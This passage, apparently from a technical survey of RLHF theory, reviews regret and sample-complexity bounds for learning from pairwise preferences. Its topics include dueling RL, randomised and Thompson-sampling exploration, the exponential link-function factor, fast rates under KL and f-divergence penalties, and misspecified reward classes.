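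RL-LOW, an algorithm presented at AAAI in 2026, achieves a faster rate on problems with clear winners. For linear rewards, its suboptimality falls exponentially, as exp(−n/H) up to a constant in the exponent, where H measures the problem's difficulty and grows as the gaps between outputs shrink. In the simplest case, one output is better than another by Δ, and the chance that it loses the majority of n direct comparisons is at most about exp(−nΔ²/8). With Δ = 0.2 and n = 2,000, the expected loss from picking the majority winner is below 0.00001, whereas 1/√n is 0.02. The exponential rate doesn't contradict the √(d/n) lower bound, which comes from problems whose gaps shrink like 1/√n.

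## Learning while choosing which comparisons to collect

A learner that can request new labels isn't limited to the comparisons in an existing dataset, but it has to choose which outputs people compare. The simplest version of this problem is the dueling bandit. In each round the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins, and the regret counts both arms. Regret stops growing only when the learner compares the best arm with itself, but the outcome of that comparison is random and reveals nothing. Every informative comparison therefore includes an arm that may be worse than the best. In 2009 Yue and Joachims introduced utilities and link functions to this setting, and in 2014 Ailon and colleagues showed how to reduce learning from comparisons to learning from rewards.

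### Duels between trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extended duels to episodes with several steps. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two policies and runs both, and a person says which of the two trajectories is better. These choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward is linear in d known features of the whole trajectory. The reward need not be a sum over steps, so a robot could earn reward for ending where it started. In the simpler version, the learner knows the dynamics and can compute the expected features φ(π) of any policy.

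Each round has three steps.

1. The learner fits the weights to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every policy π that could still be the best. A policy stays if no rival π′ has an estimated reward more than γ · ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ above its own. The distance is in the norm of V_t⁻¹, where V_t adds up the matrices x xᵀ for the feature differences x of past duels, and γ is the radius of a confidence set.
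3. Among the remaining policies, it runs the two that are furthest apart in this norm. The labels so far say least about the difference in reward between these two.

The optimism is in the second step, which gives each policy the benefit of the doubt.

To bound the regret, Pacchiano and colleagues show that with high probability the true weights stay within γ of the fitted ones in every round. The best policy π⋆ therefore always stays in the candidate set, because its true reward is at least as high as any other policy's and the estimated gap between them is off by at most γ times their distance. Either policy π that the learner runs is also a candidate, so its estimated reward is at most γ · ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π)‖ below that of π⋆, and the estimated gap is off by at most the same amount. Since the learner runs the two candidates that are furthest apart, at distance w_t, π is no further than w_t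 from π⋆, and its true reward is at most 2γw_t lower.

What remains is to add up the distances. Suppose that there are d perpendicular directions and that each duel tests one of them with a feature difference of 1. After n duels in one direction, the distance is about 1/√n. If each direction gets T/d duels, its distances add up to about 2√(T/d), and all d directions together contribute 2√(dT). A general argument about the determinant of V_t gives the same order for any sequence of duels, up to a logarithm. The radius γ is of order κ√d, again up to a logarithm, where κ is the largest inverse slope of the link. Multiplying the two gives

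Regret(T) ≤ C · κ · d · √T · log T,

where C depends on the bounds on features and weights. (The labels concern sampled trajectories and the regret concerns averages over them, which adds a term without κ.) The dependence on d and T is nearly the best possible, since ordinary linear bandits already have a lower bound of order d√T.

The number of states does not appear in this bound because the learner knows the dynamics. If the learner has to estimate them, the bound gains two terms of order H²√(SAdT) and H^(3/2) · S√(AdT), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

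The method's weakness is its third step. Planning algorithms work backwards through an episode, so they need an objective that is a sum over steps. The distance between two policies is a norm that can't be written as such a sum. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that maximising this kind of norm is computationally intractable even with a finite number of states. The theorem therefore shows how many labels are enough, but doesn't provide a way to use them in a reasonable time.

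### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues asked whether existing reinforcement learning algorithms could do the exploring instead. These algorithms need a numerical reward for each trajectory, but people supply only comparisons, so a preference-to-reward interface converts comparisons into rewards. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference for comparisons. It also maintains a confidence set of reward functions, which starts as the whole class. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, there are three cases.

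1. If the algorithm has requested τ before, the interface returns the stored answer.
2. If all functions in the confidence set agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, the interface returns the value under any one of them. No person is involved.
3. Otherwise people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface inverts the link function at the observed win rate and returns the result. It then removes every reward function whose squared errors on all such results add up to more than ε₀²/4.

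The third case can occur at most d times, where d is the eluder dimension. Any two functions left in the confidence set have squared differences that sum to at most ε₀² on the trajectories people have already judged. If they still differ by 2ε₀ on τ, then τ is independent of those trajectories in the sense used to define d. After the last such case, the interface answers every request without asking a person, however many more trajectories the algorithm needs.

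The number m must be large enough that the interface never removes the true reward. The interface's squared errors on up to d trajectories must sum to at most ε₀²/4, so each error may be about ε₀/(2√d). If the link's slope is at least α, this requires estimating the win rate to within about αε₀/(2√d), which takes about d/(α²ε₀²) labels. For d such trajectories, the total is about d²/(α²ε₀²) labels.

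Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three assumptions. The true reward lies in the class. The learner knows the link, which has σ(0) = 1/2 and a slope of at least α > 0 between −H and H. And the reinforcement learning algorithm is robust, meaning that it finds a policy with suboptimality at most ε from C(ε) samples even if every reward is off by as much as g(ε). Setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2, the algorithm with the interface then finds such a policy from the same C(ε) samples and

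about d²/(α² · g(ε)²) labels,

up to logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class extended by constant shifts. Robustness is a mild requirement. For standard algorithms on a finite table of states, g(ε) is of order ε/H.

The number of labels can be large even when it doesn't grow with C(ε). For S states, A actions and comparisons of single actions, Wang and colleagues bound the number of episodes by H³SA/ε² and the number of labels by H²S²A²/(α²ε²). The logistic link has α ≤ 1/4, so, ignoring constants, the bound on labels exceeds the bound on episodes whenever H < 16SA. The interface saves labels mainly when the reward is much simpler than the dynamics, for instance when the reward depends on only a few features of a complicated environment.

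Comparing whole trajectories increases 1/α² further, to about 485 million with ten steps. The fixed trajectory used for comparison also seems a poor choice where the link is flat, since a good trajectory will beat a random one almost every time. It is also not easy to get m independent labels for the same pair. Wang and colleagues doubt that one person would rank several copies of the same two items independently, so the labels would have to come from many people.

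Building comparisons directly into one particular optimistic algorithm makes the number of labels linear in d, but that number then also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

### Exploring by adding noise

Randomised exploration avoids the search over pairs of policies. The learner adds Gaussian noise to its fitted reward, with more noise in directions that the labels cover poorly, and plans as if the noisy reward were true. With at least a constant probability, the noisy reward is optimistic enough that the learner tries policies it has underrated. If the reward is a sum over steps, so is the noisy reward, and ordinary planning still works.

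Wu and Sun (2023) used this idea in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* to get the first algorithm with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time. They assume a linear decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features of the state and action. The learner adds noise to its estimates of future value as well as to the reward. It compares a trajectory from its current policy with one from the previous round's policy. If both came from the current policy, they would become more alike as the policy settled, and the learner would gain little information from comparing them.

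The algorithm requests a label only if two random draws of the reward disagree about the pair by more than a threshold on average. With a threshold of 1/√T, the main term of the regret is

d³ · H^(5/2) · √(κ + B²) · √T,

where B bounds the reward weights. There is also a term d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · (κ + B²)^(3/2) that doesn't grow with T. For d = H = 10, its first two factors already come to 10¹⁴, more than the learner could lose in a trillion rounds. "Polynomial" is thus a statement about how the bound scales, and it says little about problems of ordinary size.

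Lowering the threshold reduces regret but requires more labels. A threshold of T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−a) from T^(2a) labels. With constants set to 1, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 if people label every round, and about 32,000 if they label only 1,000 rounds. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound for dueling bandits in 2023 which shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off in its dependence on T.

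Schlaginhaufen and colleagues drop the assumption of linear dynamics but still require a linear reward. Their method draws a noisy reward, gives it to any reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for a given reward, and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. The regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. The randomness adds a factor of √d compared with the d√T of the intractable search, but a sharper confidence set replaces κ with √κ, a reduction by a factor of 148 when κ is 22,028.

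A variant centres the noise on zero instead of on the fitted reward. It explores without optimising for reward, so its regret may grow linearly, but its final policy has suboptimality of order √(κd³/T). Reaching suboptimality ε therefore takes on the order of κd³/ε² labels.

Waiting for a person's answer in every round is impractical, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also collect pairs in batches. The learner sends out a batch only when the determinant of its feature matrix has grown by a factor of 1 + C. This limits the number of batches to order d log T and raises the regret by a factor of only √(1 + C). Within a batch, a greedy procedure picks the pairs that add most to the determinant and stops once they provide as much information as one label on every pair. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version performed about as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward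 and used far fewer labels than the version without selection. The labels came from the simulator's own reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with labels from people.

Thompson sampling starts from a prior over reward functions and models of the dynamics. In each round the learner draws one of each from its posterior distribution and follows the best policy for that draw. Wu and Sun prove that the Bayesian regret, the expected regret when the problem is drawn from the prior, grows as √T for general function classes with a small eluder dimension. This bound is an average over the prior, so regret on a particular problem may be much higher. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, reach the same rate without a model of the dynamics by drawing functions that predict the total future reward of each action.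 They assume that the function class is closed under one step of planning, which is stronger than realizability. Exact sampling from a posterior is rarely feasible for large models, and earlier work on Thompson sampling approximated it by bootstrapping.

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee, up to logarithms | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | linear trajectory reward, known dynamics | regret κd√T | intractable search over pairs of policies |
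| Wang and colleagues | robust base algorithm | κ²d²/g(ε)² labels for suboptimality ε | base algorithm plus a confidence set of rewards |
| Wu and Sun, added noise | linear rewards and dynamics | regret d³H^(5/2)√((κ + B²)T) | polynomial time |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | linear reward | regret √(κd³T) | a full planning run in each round |
| Wu and Sun, Thompson sampling | correct prior, small eluder dimension | Bayesian regret of order √T, with a factor κ | sampling from a posterior |
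| Feng and Fu | correct prior, closed class of value functions | Bayesian regret of order √T | sampling from a posterior |

### Removing the exponential factor

All these bounds still contain the exponential factor from the flat link. The learner could avoid it by comparing outputs of similar quality, but it needs a good output to compare other good outputs against, and it doesn't have one at the start.

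Chen and colleagues, who had traced the exponential factor to the choice of pairs, solve this by climbing in stages. Each stage has a fixed sampler, a policy that supplies the second output of every comparison, and the learner tries to win against it as often as the best policy would. Their preference regret adds up the shortfall:

Σ over t of [P(π⋆ beats the sampler) − P(π_t beats the sampler)].

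Earlier optimistic methods for language models gave a bonus to reward functions under which the learner could achieve a high reward. Chen and colleagues instead base the bonus on the learner's win rate against the sampler, which adds one term to the DPO loss. Labels measure win rates directly, so the learner doesn't need to invert the link function. The preference regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes when the KL penalty is weak enough.

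A small preference regret implies a small ordinary regret only if the sampler is good. Let y′ be the sampler's output, y the learner's and y⋆ the best, and let R be the largest possible gap in reward. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

This is because y then beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y⋆ is far better than y, it beats y′ noticeably more often than y does, so a large loss in reward always lowers the win rate.

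A poor sampler still helps the learner improve. Suppose the best output is 8 better than the sampler's and beats it 99.97% of the time. Bringing the learner's win rate up to 95% doesn't take exponentially many labels, and an output that wins 95% of the time is already 2.9 better than the sampler's. The learner's policy becomes the next sampler, and after about R stages the sampler is good enough for the inequality to apply. The total number of samples needed for suboptimality ε is of order

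d · R⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²,

up to further logarithms, where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions in the class. This was the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model to be polynomial in the reward range, and it refuted a conjecture that the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

If older bounds grow as κ², or about e^(2R), the R⁷ factor here is smaller only when R is above about 7, with constants set to 1. The theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in d features of the pair. These differ from the features of the reward, and the theorem doesn't specify how large d must be for a given class of rewards. An extension replaces d with a more general measure of complexity.

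In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model replaced the human judge. After three rounds of training, the new method won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for a method with a reward-based bonus and 72.4% for repeated DPO without any bonus. The implementation left out part of the new method's bonus because generating new outputs was too slow. A gain of less than one percentage point is weak evidence that the exponential factor was limiting training in practice.

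*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some optimistic methods do incur the exponential factor in their KL regret, even in a bandit without prompts. In one family of these methods, the learner draws both outputs from its current policy and favours reward functions under which a large improvement over a fixed calibration policy is possible.

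Their first counterexample has three outputs with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy produces each equally often, and the calibration policy mostly produces the best one. With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between the two poor outputs, or between one of them and itself. This gives no information about how the poor outputs compare with the best one, so the optimistic reward estimate is the lowest possible for the best output and the highest, r_max, for one of the poor ones. The next policy produces the best output with probability at most e^(−η·r_max), and the learner goes on comparing the two poor outputs. These labels don't reduce its uncertainty about the gap that matters, which is between the best output and the poor ones.

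With probability at least 16%, this continues for e^(η·r_max)/2 rounds, and the learner loses at least 1/2 in each. When η·r_max is 20, that is about 240 million rounds. Li and Yan note that the best KL coefficient for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02, so η is between 50 and 100.

Other methods draw the second output from the reference policy instead, and fail for a different reason. In the second counterexample, the reference policy nearly always gives an output with reward 0, and the two alternatives have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. Both alternatives beat the reward-0 output almost every time, so the labels don't show which alternative is better. If the reference policy gives the two alternatives rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for as many as e^(r_max)/2 rounds.

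Li and Yan's remedy is to let the calibration policy move. In each round it is the learner's current policy, and people compare an output from that policy with one from the policy before it. The comparison then tests the gap that the optimism was about, and the opponent improves along with the learner. The regret bound assumes that whenever people prefer one output to another with odds of at least τ, the reference policy gives the better output at least 1/M times as often as the worse one. Then the regret is at most

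[τ + M^(1/η) · T^((1+η)/(1+2η))] × a polynomial in A, r_max and log T,

where A is the number of outputs. Without a KL penalty, the rate is √T. At η = 1 the exponent is 2/3, and at η = 50 it is 0.505. A poor reference policy does little harm when the penalty is weak: for M = 10,000 and η = 50, the factor M^(1/η) is only 1.2.

For moderate η this is slower than √T, and Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable when removing the exponential factor. Existing results are consistent with this. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a simple algorithm can achieve KL regret logarithmic in T, but the bound contains a factor exponential in η. The polynomial bound treats every output as a separate arm and grows at least as fast as A². A language model has far too many possible outputs for such a bound to be useful, and nobody has yet extended the result to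 prompts or to outputs that share features.

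## Faster rates when the policy is penalised for leaving a reference policy

Li and Yan's regret bound grows somewhat faster than √T. KL regret can grow far more slowly, as log T, and with fixed data the corresponding loss can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Both improvements come from the KL penalty, which ensures that small errors in the reward cause almost no loss, at least when loss is measured by the penalised objective.

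### Why small errors cost so little

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two answers equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and η = 1. The tilted policy, which is the best policy here, gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. A learner that estimates the reward gap as 1.1 gives it 75.0% of the time. This learner gets 0.0192 more reward than the best policy but incurs 0.0202 more penalty, so its reward minus penalty is only about 0.001 lower. If its estimate is off by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss is about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller, because near the best policy the extra penalty almost exactly cancels any gain in reward.

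The same holds in general. By the KL-gap identity, a policy π loses exactly (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_η) on the regularised objective. Fix a prompt, and let v = g − r be the error of an estimated reward g. Let π_s be the tilted policy for the reward r + s·v, so that s = 0 gives π_η and s = 1 gives the learner's policy π_g. Write L(s) for the logarithm of the average of exp(sηv) under π_η. Then log(π_g/π_η) = ηv − L(1), and L′(1) is the average of ηv under π_g, so

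KL(π_g ‖ π_η) = L′(1) − L(1) = ∫₀¹ s · L″(s) ds.

L″(s) is η² times the variance of v under π_s, written Var_s(v). Dividing by η gives the loss:

J_η(π_η) − J_η(π_g) = η · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(v) ds ≤ (η/2) · max over s of Var_s(v).

The loss is thus quadratic in the error. After t observations the error is typically about 1/√t. A learner whose loss is proportional to its error adds up terms of size 1/√t, which come to about 2,000 over a million rounds. With squared errors the terms are 1/t, and they come to about 14. (Two things can break this argument: a reward class without the true reward, which leaves an error that never shrinks, and heavy-tailed errors, which can keep the variance large.)

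### Logarithmic regret

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this objective that needs no coverage assumption. Their learner fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus to each output's score to reflect its uncertainty, and samples from the tilted policy for the total. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a finite class 𝓡, then with probability at least 1 − δ

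Regret(T) ≤ C · η · d · log(|𝓡|T/δ),

where C is a constant and d is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared uncertainties.

The variance formula involves every policy π_s between the best one and the learner's, but the learner has data only from its own policies. The bonus solves this problem by making v at least zero on every output, with high probability. As s rises, π_s shifts towards outputs with larger v. Since v is not negative, the average of v² under π_s rises too, and is largest under the learner's current policy. The regret in each round is therefore at most η times the average of v² under that policy, and v is at most twice the bonus. Earlier analyses of similar optimistic learners dropped the penalty terms partway through, which left a sum of bonuses instead of squared bonuses and gave a rate of √T.

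For episodes with H steps, Zhao and colleagues replace the best policy with the learner's policy one step at a time, splitting the loss into H one-step losses. The regret remains logarithmic, with an extra factor of H² when total future rewards are scaled between 0 and 1. This version also requires a function class closed under one step of planning.

Their learner sees a noisy score for each output instead of a comparison. They expect the result to carry over to comparisons, and later papers prove logarithmic bounds for that case. The range of the reward matters more than this difference in feedback. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest inverse slope κ of the logistic link is only about 5, so the exponential factor isn't visible in the bound. If rewards span a range R, dividing them by R turns η into ηR, and with comparisons the bound again includes the exponential factor caused by the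 link's flatness.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out almost exactly when the fast rate applies. For A outputs, no prompts and visible noisy rewards, they prove KL regret of about

- ηA · log²T when η is at most √(T/A), and
- √(AT) when η is larger.

Their lower bounds match these upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. The condition on η means that the fast rate starts only after about η²A rounds. With η = 50 and A = 1,000 outputs, it starts after about 2.5 million rounds, and before then KL regret can grow as fast as regret without a penalty.

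To get the factor A in the lower bound, Ji and colleagues construct problems in which half the outputs have unknown rewards, each slightly above or below 1/2. They need many unknown rewards because a strong penalty keeps every good policy close to a uniform reference policy, so misjudging one output's reward by Δ adds only about ηΔ²/A to the regret per round. After t rounds, a learner can't reliably detect differences of √(A/t), so its mistakes on all these outputs together add about ηA/t. Summing over T rounds gives ηA · log T.

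In simulations with four outputs and a million rounds, the worst-case regret grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty and η between 5 and 500, growth slowed gradually over the rounds, most of all for the smallest η.

### The same rate from fixed data

With fixed data the learner can't sample from its own policy to check its errors. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use pessimism to reverse the argument above. Subtracting an uncertainty bonus makes v at most zero on every output. The average of v² under π_s then falls as s rises, so it is largest at s = 0, under π_η. The data therefore only need to cover π_η. The number of samples needed for a loss of ε on the regularised objective is of order

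η · D² · log|𝓡| / ε,

up to logarithms, where D² compares squared errors under π_η with squared errors on the data.

They also show that some problems require at least about min{η/ε, 1/ε²} · C · log|𝓡| samples, where C is the largest ratio of π_η to the reference policy. C can grow exponentially with η, and so can the number of samples required. In Huang and colleagues' rare-answer example, with n = 1,000 and η = 20, the tilted policy for the correct reward gives the good rare answer about 1,900 times as often as the reference policy does. A thousand comparisons are far too few for a guarantee proportional to C, which is consistent with the failure of the KL penalty there.

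With a penalty based on the χ² divergence, the learner needs neither the coverage condition nor pessimism. This penalty is steep enough to keep both the learner's policy and the best regularised policy close to the reference policy, so the learned reward only has to be accurate on the reference policy's outputs. The number of samples needed is again of order η · log|𝓡| / ε. In simulations with linear rewards, better coverage lowered the loss under the KL penalty but made little difference under the χ² penalty once the samples were large. The two losses measure different objectives, however, and the best policy under the χ² objective may earn less reward than the best policy under the KL objective. The same paper extends its results to pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

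*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reaches the 1/ε rate when the two policies in the KL penalty are swapped. For finitely many outputs, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best regularised policy as necessary and sufficient.

### Learning without a bonus

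Calculating a bonus requires finding the two reward functions that disagree most about an output while agreeing on past data, which is rarely feasible for a large model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that the learner can omit the bonus. "Greedy" here means sampling from the tilted policy for the fitted reward without a bonus, so the policy is still random. In each round, people compare an output from this policy with one from the reference policy, and the learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood.

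This works because the penalty already forces the learner to explore. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps the probability that any tilted policy gives an output within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's, a limit that doesn't exist without a penalty. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy π_s in the variance formula, up to a factor of e^η, whether the learner's errors are positive or negative.

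Under the Bradley–Terry model, the resulting KL regret is of order e^η · d · log(|𝓡|T/δ). For η = 1 the exponential factor is only 2.7, but for η = 10 it is about 22,000. With all other constants set to 1, e^η · log T is then smaller than √T only after about 340 billion rounds. With fixed data, the greedy learner reaches a loss of ε from

6η · e^(2η+1) · C₀ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of outputs from the reference policy. For C₀ = 1, log(|𝓡|/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 120,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 80 trillion at η = 10.

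The accompanying simulations used six outputs, linear rewards and η = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, and its regret grew at a similar rate. The guarantee is strongest at this setting, so the simulations don't show whether a bonus becomes worthwhile when the penalty is weak.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence is an f-divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref at a prompt x₀ is the average of f(x) over outputs y drawn from π_ref, where x = π(y|x₀)/π_ref(y|x₀). Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL penalty.

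*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for a large part of this family when comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner compares an output from its current policy with one from the previous policy and adds a bonus to the fitted reward. The bound has the same form as for KL, multiplied by the largest value of 1/(x · f″(x)) over the ratios x that the policies can reach. This factor is large where the penalty curves only slightly, because a small error in the reward then changes the policy a lot.

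| Penalty | f(x) | Factor at ratio x |
|---|---|---|
| KL | x log x | 1 |
| KL plus χ² | x log x + (x − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2x) |
| Jensen–Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | 1 + x |
| KL with the policies swapped | −log x | x |

For an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, x can reach 100. At x = 100, the factor is 100 for the swapped KL penalty and about 1/200 for the mixed penalty, which resembles the one Huang and colleagues use for fixed data. The theorem requires the derivative f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, so that every output keeps a positive probability. Total variation and the plain χ² divergence don't meet this condition.

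Wu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no bonus. It chooses outputs according to how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the rewards of those outputs, and its final policy has a loss of order 1/T.

### The exact rate for longer episodes

For problems with many steps, earlier 1/ε guarantees grew as H⁵. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to H³ and proved that no algorithm can do better. Here H is the effective length of an ongoing process with discounted rewards. The learner knows the rewards but not the dynamics, and it can draw N sample transitions from every combination of state and action. It then estimates the dynamics and follows the best regularised policy for the estimate. Its loss is at most of order

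min{ √(H³/N), ηH³/N },

up to logarithms, once N is larger than about H. Because the rewards are known, this result isolates the effect of the penalty and doesn't count the labels needed to learn what people prefer.

The upper bound again starts from the KL-gap identity, now applied to whole trajectories. A policy's loss is 1/η times the KL divergence between its trajectory distribution and that of the best regularised policy. Bounding the error separately at each step would give a bound that scales with H⁴. Liu avoids the extra dependence on H by tracking how errors at successive states depend on each other.

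The lower bound shows why there are two rates. Suppose the learner can't tell whether one action is better or worse than another by D. Whatever it does, its losses in the two cases add up to at least

(2/η) · log cosh(ηD/2).

For small ηD this is about ηD²/4, the quadratic loss from an error under a penalty. For large ηD it is close to D, the loss without a penalty. In the hard problems, each action leads to a loop that the process revisits about H times, so an error in the dynamics counts again on each visit. When Liu replaced the loops with chains of distinct states, the constant grew roughly as H² instead of H³. In simulations with H = 40 and N from 100 to 30 million, the measured loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula.

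### What the fast rate buys

In these results for bandits, fixed data and longer episodes, the fast rate begins only once the loss falls below about 1/η. That has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses the penalty only as a means of finding the policy with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives the best answer with probability p, the best regularised policy can fall short of π⋆ by as much as

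J(π⋆) − J(π_η) ≤ log(1/p)/η.

To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, η must be about log(1/p)/ε. Then 1/η is below ε whenever p is less than about 37%, so the target accuracy lies in the slow regime. For example, with 100 equally likely answers and ε = 0.01, η must be about 460. With constants set to 1, the fast rate of ηA/ε then gives 4.6 million samples, compared with 1 million from A/ε². Liu also finds that approximating the unregularised optimum in longer episodes brings back the 1/ε² rate.

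A very strong penalty makes the guarantee easy to meet because the reference policy is already close to the best regularised policy. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so by the variance formula the reference policy loses at most η/8. At η = 0.08, it is within 0.01 of the best regularised policy before any data is labelled.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines one gap in plain reward and another on the regularised objective. Even when both compare the learner with π_η, the plain gap shrinks more slowly because it is proportional to the reward error. In the example with two answers, an error of 0.1 in the difference between their rewards changes the plain reward by 0.019, and an error of 0.01 changes it by 0.002.

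The fast rate is therefore useful when staying near the reference policy is part of the goal, for example to preserve the variety of a model's answers. It can also help when one answer is clearly best. If the best of 100 equally likely answers leads every other by at least 0.2, η = 46 brings the shortfall below 0.01. With such a gap, the tilted policy's probability of a worse answer falls exponentially with η, so η has to grow only like log(1/ε).

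### Counting only the top-ranked answer

When the best answer's reward is clearly higher than the others, a learner may identify that answer long before it has estimated every reward precisely. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures this with "temperature-zero regret", which in each round compares the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest with the truly best answer. People still compare outputs drawn at random from the tilted policy, but this regret excludes the reward lost on those outputs.

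The table shows the loss per round in the two-answer example with η = 1, where the true gap is 1.

| Estimated gap | Ordinary regret | KL regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 1 |

Errors in the learned reward don't affect temperature-zero regret if they leave the ranking of answers intact, but an error that reverses the ranking adds the full difference in true reward between the answers. This measure suits a developer who uses the learned reward to select one answer at the end.

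For this measure, Kang proves that the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed number however long the learner runs. With fixed data from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Both theorems assume that the reward class contains the true reward and meets two conditions.

- The class is compact, meaning that finitely many reward functions approximate all of it to any given accuracy and that it contains its limits, and each reward is continuous in the output.
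- Under every reward function in the class, on almost every prompt, one answer leads all others by at least a fixed Δ.

Together these conditions imply that any reward function with the wrong top answers predicts people's choices worse than the true one by at least some fixed amount. The penalty keeps the learner's data close enough to the reference policy's to reveal this difference. The probability that such a function still fits best after t rounds therefore falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

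The gap condition is very restrictive because it applies to every reward function in the class. Suppose one function ranks answer A first and another ranks B first. Any continuous path between them, such as one created by adjusting the weights of a linear model or a neural network, must pass through a function under which two answers tie for first. The condition rules out ties, so if such paths connect all the functions in a class, they must agree on the best answer to almost every prompt, and there is nothing left to learn. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

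The fixed limit on regret can also be very large. It is proportional to 1/c, where c is the exponential rate, and for pairs of outputs with rewards of size at most B, c contains a factor e^(−8ηB). If B = 1, η = 1, and every reward function with wrong top answers has an average log loss at least 0.1 above the true one's, then 1/c is about 280 million, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything over a run of ordinary length.

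In practice learning can be much quicker. Kang ran the greedy learner on the six-output test problem from the greedy-sampling simulations, with η between 1 and 3, and its cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. With fixed data, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than one proportional to 1/n. The true reward had a gap of at least 0.27 on all 20,000 prompts, because candidate test problems with small gaps were rejected. But the fitted class included a reward of zero for every answer, which violated the condition on gaps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the quick learning here.

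## When no reward model in the class matches the true reward

The guarantees so far assume that the learner's class contains the true reward. Real reward models rarely satisfy this assumption, since no linear function of 4,096 features is likely to reproduce people's values on every possible answer. Suppose the best reward model in the class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere. For linear rewards without a KL penalty, the learner can lose about √d times that error in every round. A KL penalty makes the loss quadratic in the error, but the learner still incurs it in every round.

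### How fitting amplifies the error

The classical results concern learners that see numerical rewards, and a small example in that setting shows how fitting a model can magnify its error. Suppose each of d simple outputs has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and a further output has all d features equal to 1/√d. The true reward is ζ for the simple outputs and 0 for the further one. A reward of zero everywhere is linear and never errs by more than ζ. But a learner that tests only the simple outputs fits a weight of ζ to every feature and predicts d · ζ/√d = √d · ζ for the further output. With d = 100 and ζ = 0.05, it predicts 0.5 when the true reward is 0. The small errors all have the same sign, so they add up when the learner extrapolates.

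Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a learner can always keep the amplification to about this level. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. If the absolute weights sum to W, errors of size ζ can shift the prediction by at most Wζ. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 implies that the learner can choose which outputs to test, and how often, so that W is at most √d for every output at once. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly cruder choice that needs only about 4d · log log d different outputs. Without noise, picking the output with the highest prediction then loses at most

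2ζ(1 + √(2d)).

With 4,096 features, the learner tests about 35,000 outputs and loses at most 183ζ. This bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if ζ is below about 0.0005.

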